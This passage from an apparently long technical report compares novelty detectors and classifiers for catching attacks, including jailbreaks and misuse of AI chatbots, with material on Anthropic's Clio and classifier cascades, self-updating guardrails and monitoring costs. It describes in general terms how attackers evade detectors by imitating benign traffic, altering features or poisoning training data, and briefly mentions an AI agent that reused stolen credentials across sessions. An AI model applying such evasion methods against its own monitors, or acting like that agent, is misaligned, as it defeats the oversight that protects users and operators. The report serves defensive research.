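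The system entered public beta in November 2026. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the system sends suspicious patterns to the customer's own security team. The article also mentions an earlier operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

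Accumulating evidence requires keeping data, which many customers in regulated industries found difficult to accept when Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5. The new system lets them store the logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the length of the rolling window or any detection or false-positive rates, so it doesn't show how well the approach works.

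### A game against an attacker who knows the detector

V describes a given attack, but an attacker may choose the attack after studying the detector. *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2006) treats this as a game. The operator knows exactly how common each input is in benign data and chooses the probability of flagging each one, within a permitted false-positive rate. The attacker then chooses how often to use each input. The operator wants the highest detection rate against the worst attack the game allows.

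Suppose the operator must use a fixed rule, which either always flags a given input or never does. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that flagging the inputs that are rarest in benign data is optimal, provided that the attacker has enough freedom. Roughly, whenever an attack uses one input more often than a rarer one, the attacker must also be able to swap how often it uses each. The attacker must be able to do the same with any two equally common inputs.

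The proof starts with a rule that flags a common input and passes a rarer one. Flagging the rarer input instead lowers the false-positive rate. This swap would help only an attack that uses the common input more often than the rarer one. But that attacker could have done just as well against the original rule by swapping how often it used each input. The swap therefore never makes the worst case worse, and repeating it leads to a rule that flags the rarest inputs.

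This condition fails for many imitation attacks. In the longer *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010), El-Yaniv and Nisenson expect a sophisticated intruder to watch legitimate use and then copy its most common patterns. The attack might then show those patterns even more often than benign data do.

In an example from both papers, three inputs make up 6%, 9% and 85% of benign data, and the permitted false-positive rate is 10%. A fixed rule can flag the first input or the second, but not both. If the attacker uses the three inputs 1%, 2% and 97% of the time, flagging the second catches twice as many attacks as flagging the first, even though the first is rarer in benign data. The difference can be much larger, as it was for the attack concentrated at 0.

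The operator has to know that the attacker favours common inputs. An attacker who can choose any distribution will always defeat a fixed rule by using an input it doesn't flag. The operator can do slightly better by flagging requests at random at the permitted false-positive rate. If that rate is 1%, this catches 1% of attacks whatever the attacker does, and El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that nothing can guarantee more.

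#### When randomising helps

Randomising is more useful when the attacker can't imitate benign data perfectly. Suppose one kind of request makes up 90% of benign traffic and ten rare kinds make up 1% each. With a 5% false-positive rate, a fixed rule can flag five of the rare kinds. If the attack works only with rare kinds of request, an attacker who knows the rule uses one of the five it doesn't flag and always gets through. Flagging half of all rare requests at random has the same false-positive rate and catches 50% of these attacks.

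El-Yaniv and Nisenson express the attacker's constraint as a minimum KL divergence from benign data. They prove that the worst attack uses at most two inputs, one rare and one common, unless the attacker can always use an input that the operator flags least often. The operator can then find the best flagging probabilities with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. In the example with ten rare kinds, an attacker who must meet a minimum divergence of 3 bits has to use a rare kind about 59% of the time. Flagging half of the rare requests therefore catches about 29% of attacks, while any fixed rule catches none.

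The benefit also depends on the benign data. In an example from the 2010 paper, 16 inputs each make up 5% of benign data and one makes up 20%. Even with a 3-bit minimum, the operator can do no better than flag every input at the same rate. The attacker has to use one of the rarer inputs about 75% of the time, but those inputs make up 80% of benign data, so flagging them more often would raise the false alarm rate more than the detection rate.

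In their numerical tests, with 50 inputs and a 5% false-positive rate, randomised rules had much lower worst-case error than fixed rules until the required divergence became large. Both kinds of rule were ineffective when the required divergence was small, which agrees with the limit from Pinsker's inequality.

These results describe a single attempt. If the operator flags an attacker half the time, the attacker needs two attempts on average to get through. Randomising therefore works best when an alarm has lasting consequences, such as a suspended account. The results also assume that the operator knows the benign distribution exactly, so a detector trained on limited data shouldn't be expected to do better in the worst case.

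### What imitation costs the attacker

An attack that looks benign may also do less damage. Suppose that, in the one-feature example, the damage from a request equals its value, the attacker can set that value exactly, and an alarm stops the request. With a fixed cut-off at 2.33, the attacker sends requests just below it, and the detection rate is zero. But each request does less than half the damage of one at +5, so the detector has still reduced the harm.

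Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, include the attacker's reward in the game. If the operator can see what the attacker does, and an undetected action is worth R to the attacker, the best detector inspects it with probability

1 − w/R

or not at all when R is below w. The constant w is the most that the attacker can expect to gain per action. An action worth R gets through with probability w/R, so its average gain is w whatever its size. The operator lowers w until the detector uses up its permitted false-positive rate.

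In the one-feature example, a 1% false-positive rate allows a w of about 1.61. The detector then inspects 31% of requests at 2.33 and 68% of those at +5. This reduces an informed attacker's average gain from 2.33 under the fixed cut-off to 1.61, but a careless attacker at +5 gets through 32% of the time, whereas the fixed cut-off would have stopped every such request.

The density of benign data determines how many requests the operator can inspect. The operator then chooses which to inspect based on what an attacker would gain from each, so even a rare request needs no inspection if it would be useless to an attacker.

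Detection is harder when attacks and ordinary activity mix. Petrova and colleagues give the example of an intruder who copies a 100 MB file through a cloud-storage service that the computer's owner also uses. The defender sees only the total uploaded each hour. To keep that total within the owner's usual range, the intruder has to upload more slowly, which gives the defender more time to notice the break-in by other means.

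For such cases, they train a neural network to make the attacker's best options equally rewarding while keeping the false-positive rate below its limit. They tested their methods on real look-ups of internet addresses, which intruders can use to smuggle out data. An informed attacker could steal data 50% faster against the best ordinary anomaly detector than against theirs. This is encouraging, but the test used only three features, and the operator has to know how much each action is worth to the attacker, which is easier to estimate for stolen megabytes than for a chatbot's answer.

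### Detecting small alterations

Another kind of imitation starts from a particular input and changes it slightly. In image recognition, an *adversarial example* is an image with a small alteration that makes a classifier give the wrong label. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting these alterations and labelling the altered images correctly are closely related tasks. Many researchers had hoped that detection would be easier.

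The detector in this proof is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust up to distance ε around an image if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, without rejecting anything:

1. Run the detector on the input, and use its label if it gives one.
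2. If it rejects the input, search within distance ε/2 for another input that it accepts.
3. Use the label of that input.

Suppose the input is an image altered by at most ε/2. The search must succeed, because the original image is within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. Anything the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered image, and so within ε of the original. The detector must label any accepted input that close to the original correctly, so the new classifier is right.

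Conversely, an operator can turn a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 into a detector that is robust up to ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently. Being allowed to reject inputs therefore doubles the distance up to which the system is robust. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can detect about twice as many errors as they can correct.

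Researchers can use this to check whether published results are plausible. One detector's reported results implied 75% accuracy on small photographs altered by up to 2.9 units, which would mean that a classifier could reach 75% accuracy at 1.45 units. The best known classifier reached only 30% at that distance. Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most of the detectors' designers had tested them only against fixed attacks, and researchers later defeated many of the detectors with attacks designed to evade them.

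Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theory much better. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a certain distance, and one detector had 37% at twice that distance.

The theorem gives an operator who already has a classifier reason to doubt that putting a novelty detector in front of it will easily stop slightly altered attacks. But the theorem doesn't account for computing time. The search in step 2 may be impossible to complete in practice, so a fast robust detector need not lead to a fast robust classifier. Tramèr replies, reasonably but without proof, that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and the construction needs no extra data.

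The theorem also needs a measure of distance in which the direct distance between two inputs is never longer than a route through a third. Such measures exist for pixel values, but Tramèr notes that the usual way of measuring a patch stuck onto an image does not qualify. It is also hard to define a useful distance between a plain harmful request and the same request presented as a story, so the theorem has little bearing on most jailbreaks. The theorem also combines false alarms and missed attacks into one error rate, so it does not account for an operator's need to keep false alarms low when attacks are rare.

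### Features the attacker can't change

Attackers control only part of what a detector measures. In Zaro's network data, they could influence 42 of the 82 features, including how much their own computer sent and when. They could not directly change the victim's replies or certain protocol fields.

These fixed features set a minimum for V. If they alone put the attack at a distance of 0.8 from benign data, changing the other features can't bring V below 0.8. Whether a detector benefits depends on how it uses the fixed features.

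In the earlier example with 100 features, the attack shifts one feature by 3. If the attacker can't change that feature but can set the other 99 to their most ordinary value, 0, the ideal classifier still catches 75% of the attacks because it uses only the shifted feature. The novelty detector adds up the squares of all 100 features. That sum now averages about 10, compared with 100 for benign requests, so the detector's detection rate falls from 5% to practically zero.

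Zaro's results show a similar contrast. An automated search altered known attacks within set limits and kept the changes that lowered the detector's score. A typical feature could change by a factor of about 1.9 at the smaller limit and about 5 at the larger. Zaro treats the larger limit as a stress test, not as a model of a realistic attacker. The table shows the percentage of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

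| Detector | Unaltered attacks | Smaller limit | Larger limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| XGBoost | 100 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Transformer | 99.9 | 94.6 | 66.7 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 90.9 | 18.7 |
| Isolation forest | 10.5 | Not given | 0.5 |
| Autoencoder | 4.6 | Not given | 2.9 |

The two tree classifiers' performance barely dropped. The isolation forest, trained only on benign data, flagged altered attacks less often than benign flows. The neural classifiers also did badly at the larger limit, so training on labelled attacks does not by itself protect a detector.

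A weak search could have made the tree classifiers look better than they are, so Zaro used an exact method on a sample of the flows to check whether any permitted alteration could escape detection. At the larger limit, it proved that at least 98.8% of flows could not escape the random forest and 99.3% could not escape XGBoost.

Zaro suggests that the trees may rely heavily on features the attacker cannot control, but does not verify this. If that is the reason, an operator might also make a novelty detector more robust by giving those features more weight.

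The results have other limitations. Zaro altered rows of features rather than live traffic, and most of the altered rows broke simple arithmetic relations, such as the one between bytes, duration and bytes per second. Enforcing eight such relations barely changed the results, but some rows may still describe traffic that no computer could send. The test also did not establish whether the altered attacks would still do damage. The novelty detectors caught so few attacks even before the alterations that the comparison is weak evidence of how imitation would affect a novelty detector that works well. The tree classifiers had trained on these attack families, so their robustness here does not carry over to new ones, as the held-out tests showed.

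Chatbot attackers face similar constraints. They can reword a prompt freely, but most need the chatbot to give a usable answer, and a classifier can check that answer for harmful content. Making a prompt look normal to one detector can also expose it to another. For example, MTK succeeded against SAA jailbreaks that lacked their strange text.

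## Running both detectors together

One detector may catch an attack that the other misses, which is a reason to run both. But each also raises false alarms of its own. The operator can act on an alarm from either detector, use one to screen inputs for the other, give novelty scores to the classifier as extra features, or send novelty alarms to reviewers without blocking anything.

### An alarm from either detector

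In the one-feature example, the classifier flags values above 2.33 and the novelty detector flags values beyond ±2.58. Each has a 1% false-positive rate, but together they flag 1.5% of benign requests, because their alarms overlap only in the upper tail. If they didn't overlap, the combined rate would be 2%. An operator who can tolerate a total false-positive rate of only 1% has to divide that 1% between the two detectors.

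Combining the two detectors is easier if their scores are on the same scale. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) uses fresh benign data to convert any novelty score into a *p-value*. If 19 of 9,999 benign requests look at least as strange as a new one, its p-value is (19 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.2%. Classifier scores convert in the same way. The operator can then flag requests with a classifier p-value of at most 0.9% or a novelty p-value of at most 0.2%, and check on separate benign data that the combined false-alarm rate is about 1%. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) combines several scores in a similar way, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

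The table shows the percentage of attacks caught for three ways of dividing a 1% budget. The left column is the share of benign requests that only the novelty detector flags. In one case the new attack shifts the single feature to −3, and in the other it shifts a different feature by 3.

| Spent on novelty alarms | One feature: known attack | One feature: new attack | 100 features: known attack | 100 features: new attack |
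|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 | 0 | 75 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 74 | 46 | 74 | 2 |
| 0.5% | 66 | 66 | 67 | 3 |

With one feature, allocating 0.1% to novelty alarms catches more attacks overall even if only 3% of attacks are new. With 100 features, allocating 0.5% catches more overall only if new attacks are nearly four times as common as known ones.

The novelty detector's value therefore depends on how much it catches with a very small budget. The best one in Wilkie and colleagues' tests caught 95% of Heartbleed at a false-positive rate of 0.08%, which would justify giving it a small share of the budget, but it needed a rate far above 1% to catch 95% of SQL injection.

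### A cheap detector in front of a costly one

In a *cascade*, a detector that needs little compute examines every input and passes only the suspicious ones to a detector that needs more. Anthropic's probe and the larger classifier behind it form a cascade. The system raises an alarm only if both detectors flag the input, so the second can't catch an attack that the first misses.

Suppose the low-compute first stage in the one-feature example forwards 8.6% of benign requests to the second stage. Even with this loose threshold, a classifier trained on the attack at +3 would forward only about one in 160,000 attacks at −3, while a novelty detector would forward 90% of them. A classifier is a safe first stage only if new attacks differ from benign data in roughly the same direction as known ones.

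Radio jamming may meet this condition, because a jammer has to add energy to the signal. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *CITADEL*, describe a cascade that protects the Wi-Fi links of factory sensors:

1. Each sensor measures the strength and phase of the signal at 52 frequencies, about four times a second. It groups the latest 32 measurements into a window of eight seconds.
2. A classifier with only 1,362 parameters runs on the sensor and passes on suspicious windows.
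3. A larger classifier on a nearby computer labels each of these windows as benign or as constant, sweeping or pulsed jamming.
4. The computer also calculates three novelty scores. For one of them, it compresses the window with an autoencoder, uses a diffusion model to pull the result towards familiar data, reconstructs the window and measures how much the classifier's answer changes. The other two are the classifier's lack of confidence and the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest familiar class.
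5. The system rescales and averages the three scores. It raises an alarm if the average is too high or if the classifier recognises a type of jamming.

Familiar data here includes known jamming, so a high score means a window resembles neither benign data nor a known attack. The researchers set the thresholds without using any of the 15 held-out kinds of jamming.

CITADEL caught all the known jamming, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. It marked 97.1% of the held-out jamming as unknown and misclassified most of the rest as a known type, which also raises an alarm, so the average detection rate was about 99.7%. The small classifier on the sensor passed on 8.6% of benign windows, and the later steps cleared about 95% of those. Even so, a false-positive rate of 0.4% means about 1,400 false alarms a day for each sensor, because there are four new windows a second. Many would come in runs, because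 neighbouring windows overlap almost completely.

Used alone, the reconstruction score marked 94.1% of the held-out jamming as unknown, compared with 57.2% for the Mahalanobis distance and 8.4% for lack of confidence. But these figures don't measure how many attacks the system would miss without novelty scores, because the classifier on the sensor had already flagged at least 97.5% of the windows of every held-out kind. The novelty scores may therefore matter more for recognising that an attack is new than for detecting it. The sensor's loose threshold probably helped its classifier flag so many windows. Two other supervised detectors, running at false-positive rates of 0.1% and 5.8%, caught only 45% and 56% of the held-out jamming.

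Sending every window straight to the computer changed detection of held-out jamming by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the first stage mainly saves computation. It is also the weak point against an informed attacker. In a simulation with large alterations, the strongest published attack generator got 57.9% of sweeping-jamming windows past the whole system, mostly by keeping the classifier on the sensor from flagging them. Bouferroum and colleagues argue that a jammer weak enough to do this would not disrupt the link, but they have not tested this over the air.

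Anyone building a cascade also has to calibrate the second stage on the windows that the first stage escalates. The benign windows that the sensor escalates are more unusual than average, so an autoencoder trained on all benign windows would raise too many false alarms. The researchers trained theirs further on those escalated benign windows. They tested everything in one room with one jammer, and a new site would need its own thresholds.

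### Novelty scores as extra features

A classifier can also use labelled attacks to learn how much weight to give a novelty score. In *XGBOD*, Zhao and Hryniewicki (2019) ran seven kinds of novelty detector with various settings, which gave 107 scores for each row of data. They then trained XGBoost on these scores and the original features.

They compared this with XGBoost on the original features alone, using seven datasets and 30 trials on each. They measured the share of true anomalies among the n highest-ranked rows, where n is the number of anomalies. Adding the scores raised this share on six datasets, by 0.6 to 11 percentage points. The largest gain was on a set of letters, from 62% to 73%. On mammography data with only six features, the share fell from 69% to 67%, although adding just the five most accurate scores improved it. The statistical test was too weak to confirm differences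 between individual methods.

The researchers split each dataset at random, so the test set had the same kinds of anomalies as the training set. Nothing in the method ensures it will catch new kinds. In the one-feature example, the operator could add x², which is a novelty score, to the classifier's inputs. But the log-odds of the known attack are exactly 3x − 4.5, so training would give x² a weight of zero, and the classifier would still miss the attack at −3. An operator who wants protection from new attacks has to give the novelty detector some influence that training on known attacks can't remove.

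*Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (2025) describes an alternative for when a classifier estimates the likelihood ratio poorly. The method trains one model on benign data and another on attacks, then combines their scores into a p-value.

### Novelty alarms for review only

An operator that doesn't want to block people merely for being unusual can let the classifier block requests and send novelty alarms to reviewers. The reviewers' capacity then limits how many alarms are useful. If they can read 100 requests a day, a novelty detector in the million-request service has to run at a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. Grouping similar alarms helps, because a reviewer can judge a whole group from a few examples.

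Grouping can even replace the novelty score. Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a system introduced at Anthropic, looks for patterns across conversations without defining normal use or misuse. A language model summarises each conversation, and another model turns the summaries into embeddings. A standard algorithm clusters these, and a language model gives each cluster a title and description. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so covering a million a day would cost roughly $490 a day.

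Clio found a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic. Clio also found accounts using one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude. Staff investigated each case before removing the accounts. They also used Clio to look for unexpected misuse after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and before that year's US elections.

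Clusters can also reveal a classifier's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for clusters where these ratings disagreed with Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged advice on résumés, programming questions related to security, and statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. They often missed translations of explicit material. The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, so some of the disagreements may have been Claude's errors.

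Clio finds only what happens often, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it can miss a single case of extreme misuse. The privacy version makes this worse by discarding small clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later study of how private information can leak from summaries like Clio's, puts the minimum size at perhaps 50 conversations. For safety work, Anthropic turns this minimum off and restricts the results to a few authorised staff.

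### From a new attack to a retrained classifier

Once a reviewer has confirmed a new attack, its examples can train the classifier. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that has done this on live traffic since April 2026. It updates a language model with 1.7 billion parameters that screens prompts and responses for customers of Sangfor, a Chinese security company. For new categories of harm, it works as follows:

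1. The system computes an embedding of each conversation and measures its average distance to the ten nearest training examples.
2. It keeps conversations whose distance exceeds that of 99% of the training examples, and groups them into clusters.
3. When a cluster reaches 30 conversations, reviewers decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in use or noise.
4. If it is a new harm, language models write about 4,000 examples, half of them benign. The benign examples cover the same topic, such as advice on avoiding gambling, so that the classifier does not learn to flag the topic itself.
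5. The system checks the examples, keeps those that the current classifier gets wrong and some of the others, and retrains from the original base model on all the data collected so far.
6. The new version goes live if it does well on the new harm and not much worse on any earlier one.

A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the model needs an extra stage of reinforcement learning, and people work for about two of those hours. The company's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours. On requests for help with gambling, detection rose from 43% to 99% and the false-positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, failing only on an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor examples.

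These times start when a reviewer confirms the threat, and finding it can take longer. If a new attack appeared five times a day, it would take at least six days to fill a cluster of 30. Ming and colleagues also don't say how many of the 15 threats the novelty score found. The team learned of new categories of harm mainly through customers. It collected new jailbreak techniques from customers, red-team exercises, research papers and forums because it considered automatic detection of them unreliable.

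A guardrail that updates only when its novelty detector fires can miss a threat entirely. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents such a guardrail and reports that it reached its best defence against a new attack after a median of two update steps. When Ming and colleagues tested this guardrail on six new threats, its detector did not flag two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, so the guardrail was never updated to handle them.

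A classifier may need only one real example of an attack if a language model can write variants. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) gave its defences one successful jailbreak from each of six strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations for each strategy, with different harmful requests. Retraining a classifier on them cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and of modified versions by 93.6%. Refusals of benign prompts rose only slightly. Attackers succeeded 1.3% of the time with the imitations, compared with 12% without them.

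Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, and they don't measure how long that takes. They point out that a quick response doesn't help if a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

If attacks change slowly, the classifier may be able to label its own new training data. Piet, Chow and colleagues (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025) trained a classifier on a month of labelled prompts from early 2023 and tested it on the rest of the year. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. When they retrained it every week on its own predictions, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, as many as when they retrained it on human labels.

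Self-training helped only when the classifier started with enough labelled data. With one week of labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained classifier caught 97.5% at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly less than the 98.0% it caught without retraining. Most of the jailbreaks were also repeated samples from 76 templates, drawn according to their popularity on a website, so the data may change more gradually than real attacks do.

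Self-training did little for really new attacks. The retrained classifier caught 9% and 12% of two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak. Piet and colleagues therefore added a check they call active monitoring. When the chatbot gives a harmful answer, a language model separates the request from the text around it. The system then puts ten other harmful requests into the same text and reports a jailbreak if the answers show at least five types of harm. This caught 40% and 59% of the same two kinds. The check tests what a prompt does, so it uses neither a model of benign data nor labelled attacks.

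Combining the two detectors on the ordinary jailbreaks raised detection from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. In the million-request service, that would add 1,000 false alarms a day to catch one more attack every ten days. The researchers suggest using active monitoring to show analysts possible new threats, which is a better use for it.

### Changes in benign data

A novelty detector becomes less accurate when ordinary behaviour changes, because it flags the new behaviour as strange. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes this error in images. An operator would see more alarms, many of them similar and harmless, perhaps because a customer has installed new software. To fix this, the operator can confirm that the behaviour is benign, add examples of it to the training data and reset the threshold. In the earlier example, adding twenty harmless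 conversations in Swahili was enough.

A change in the number of alarms is a useful warning because counting alarms requires no labels. At a 1% false-positive rate, the million-request service should have about 10,000 alarms a day. If requests were independent, chance would normally change this by only 100 or 200. A lasting rise to 11,000 means that either benign traffic has changed or attacks have increased, and reading a random sample of the alarms will usually show which. A fall also needs attention, since the threshold may have become too strict and the detector may be missing attacks.

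Automatically resetting the threshold to flag the top 1% of recent traffic would hide both problems. Suppose 20,000 attacks arrive in one day and all score higher than any benign request. The new threshold would flag only about 10,200 requests, so nearly half the attacks would get through. The operator should instead set the threshold from recent traffic that someone has checked. Ming and colleagues recompute their threshold from the training data after every round, so that a category no longer counts as new once the classifier has learned it.

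### Attacks in the benign training data

Regular retraining creates another risk, because the detector can learn to treat attacks that slip into the benign data as normal. In the one-feature example, suppose an attacker plants values close to +5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, until they make up 1% of the training data. A detector that learns the resulting density exactly assigns +5 about the same density as 2.14, which is well inside the range it accepts. Its detection rate for this attack falls from almost 100% to about 13%. If the planted values make up only 0.01% of the data, the detector still catches every attack of this kind.

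This fault is harder to notice than a change in benign behaviour, because alarms stop instead of increasing. The operator can replay a fixed set of old attacks after each retraining to check that the detector still catches them. For unidentified attacks, the operator can compare the old and new models on the latest data. A large group of similar requests that the old model flags and the new one accepts is either a change in benign behaviour or a planted attack, so someone should check it before the new model goes live. Axelsson's warning about gradual training suggests that an attacker who moves in small steps may get past each comparison, so the operator should also compare the new model with a much older one.

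If the group turns out to be an attack, the operator can restore the previous model, remove the examples and use them to train the classifier. This is easier when each version starts from the same base model, as at Sangfor, because the removed data then doesn't affect the next version. Limiting how many examples each customer can contribute also makes it harder for an attacker to plant bad data.

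Excluding everything the old model flags would keep out many planted attacks, but the detector would never learn new benign behaviour. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which a detector adapts to all new data, including anomalies. The paper proposes adapting only to selected inputs. Ming and colleagues keep a human decision at the start of each round for a similar reason, and accept the delay because it makes their training data harder to poison.

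## Working out whether a novelty detector pays for itself

### Why operators seldom used anomaly detection

Denning published a design for an anomaly detector in 1986, but more than twenty years later few operators ran one. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why machine learning was so rare in working intrusion detection when it did well at recommending products and filtering spam. They argued that finding attacks is a harder kind of task, for five reasons:

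- Errors cost more. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.
- Machine learning is better at recognising things like its training examples than at finding things unlike them, and good examples of attacks are scarce.
- A detector reports that a connection is unusual, while the analyst needs to know whether it is an attack and what to do about it.
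- Benign network traffic varies enormously, even within one network.
- Researchers have little realistic data to test on, because real traffic is private.

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to target a narrow, well-defined kind of attack and to find out what their detector was responding to. The rarity of real attacks still matters most for cost. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes this rarity as a main cause of alert fatigue, in which analysts get worse at judging alarms as the alarms accumulate.

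### Labels, computing and delay

Confirmed attacks on a network are rare. Yang, Chen and colleagues studied a US supercomputing centre with more than 17,000 users in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. Its security team had confirmed 227 successful attacks in 20 years, and the investigation after an attack took 53 days on average. About eleven attacks a year are too few to train most classifiers, which is the best economic argument for a novelty detector.

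A novelty detector still needs attacks for testing. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector trained only on benign data that Google has used since 2018 to catch insiders, meaning employees who misuse their access or whose accounts someone has stolen. To test it, 15 employees volunteered to spend two weeks trying to reach sensitive information outside their normal work. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) puts the full cost of a senior US security analyst at about $101 an hour. At that rate, the exercise would have cost about $120,000 if the volunteers did nothing else. Labelling text takes less of people's time, about two hours for each new harm at Sangfor, because a language model can write most of the examples.

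The cost of computing rarely decides between the two approaches. Facade trains in a few hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU that Casoria and colleagues price at $8 an hour, so a training run costs less than $100. Preparing its data takes a couple of days. *SEROA* (2026) reports a network-traffic classifier that takes 0.64 milliseconds per sample on one GPU. It could score a million samples in 11 minutes, for about $1.40 at the same rental price.

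Text costs more, mainly because of the model that processes it. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) estimates that a small classifier on top of a seven-billion-parameter embedding model costs about $5 per million texts, nearly all of it for the embeddings. A novelty detector that used the same embeddings would cost about the same. Using GPT-4o with a 4,000-token prompt would have cost $10,000 per million texts.

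The cost of a language-model monitor also depends on how often it rereads the conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) adds up the tokens a monitor reads and the tokens it writes, each at its own price. If a conversation has 20 messages of equal length and the monitor rereads everything after each one, it reads 10.5 times as many tokens as a monitor that reads each message once. A monitor that reasons before it answers writes 10 to 100 times as many tokens as one that doesn't. According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic estimates that its classifiers take roughly 1% of compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, while OpenAI says that monitoring all tool use by its Astra model has a significant cost.

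Delay matters if the detector has to block an attack. *Exstill* describes how OpenAI sometimes runs its safety reasoning model alongside the chatbot instead of making the user wait, so a harmful answer may reach the user before the model flags it. Facade's delay comes mostly from waiting for logs and scheduled jobs. This delay is acceptable for an investigation but too long for blocking an attack.

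How often a detector needs retraining depends on its design. At false-positive rates below 0.01%, a year-old Facade model detected the simulated attacks about as well as a new one, despite Google's frequent reorganisations. The model receives fresh facts each day about whom employees work with instead of memorising individuals, so it can handle a transfer or a new employee without retraining. A jailbreak classifier, by contrast, may need retraining for each new harm.

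### What a false alarm costs

If an alarm blocks a request, a false alarm frustrates a user. None of these sources estimates what that costs the operator, but Cunningham and colleagues write that a refusal rate of 0.38%, together with the computing overhead, limited the use of Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers. A novelty detector that blocked 1% of benign requests would frustrate more than twice as many users, so most operators would send its alarms to an analyst instead of blocking requests.

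Casoria and colleagues estimate that an analyst costs $59 to $101 an hour, depending on seniority, and that an alert takes 10, 30 or 60 minutes of work, depending on severity. Under their assumptions about which analysts handle which alerts, each alert costs about $11, $34 or $83. The hourly rates come from US wage statistics, but the times are estimates by experienced practitioners.

Field measurements give similar times. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues worked inside a university's security team for 14 months and gave its analysts an AI assistant. The three heaviest users closed tickets in a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, including interruptions, and the assistant seems to have saved them 30% to 50% of their time. *SherAgent* (2026) reports 10 to 20 minutes for a high-severity alert. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of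 Alerts* gives a much higher average of 75 minutes, but that figure comes from a survey commissioned by a company that sells automated investigation.

Few teams have even ten minutes for each alert. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that, at ten minutes each, 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports another vendor-commissioned survey, in which the average organisation had seven people to handle 4,330 alerts a day, and they investigated 37% of them. Working eight hours without a break, they would have had about two minutes for each alert they investigated, so many of those investigations must have been quick looks.

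Reviewers also miss attacks. *SIR-Bench* (2026) cites operational data suggesting that experienced analysts recognise 85% to 90% of real attacks when short of time. They may do worse on novelty alarms, since almost all of those are false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which one group practised on alarms that were 52% real and another on alarms that were 12% real. The first group later recognised more attacks.

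Language models can review alarms for much less. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested six automated reviewers on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. Each could search the logs for evidence. They cost between 1.6 and 10.9 cents per alert and wrongly dismissed between 3.1% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. One of the worst reviewers cost about as much as the best.

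The simpler reviewers often took a search that found nothing as proof that an alert was harmless, and four of the five dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts in such cases. The best reviewer, AIDA, uses one agent to propose a verdict, a second to challenge it and a third to decide. It requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It took 12.7 seconds per alert and sent only 12 of the 1,022 benign alerts to people. But most of the 1,022 were routine events such as successful email logins, and novelty alarms are by definition less routine.

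### The break-even rule

Suppose the operator already has a classifier and is considering a novelty detector. Each day there are N benign events. The novelty detector adds f to the false-positive rate, counting only benign events that the classifier didn't flag. If each false alarm costs c, the added daily cost is N × f × c.

There are also A attacks, of which a share q are new to the classifier. The novelty detector alone catches a share d of these new attacks, so it adds q × A × d catches. If V is the value of one extra catch, the detector pays, leaving fixed costs aside, when

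V > N f c / (q A d)

The right-hand side is the number of false alarms per extra attack caught, multiplied by the cost of each false alarm. If the reviewer recognises only a share r of the real attacks, the denominator becomes q A d r.

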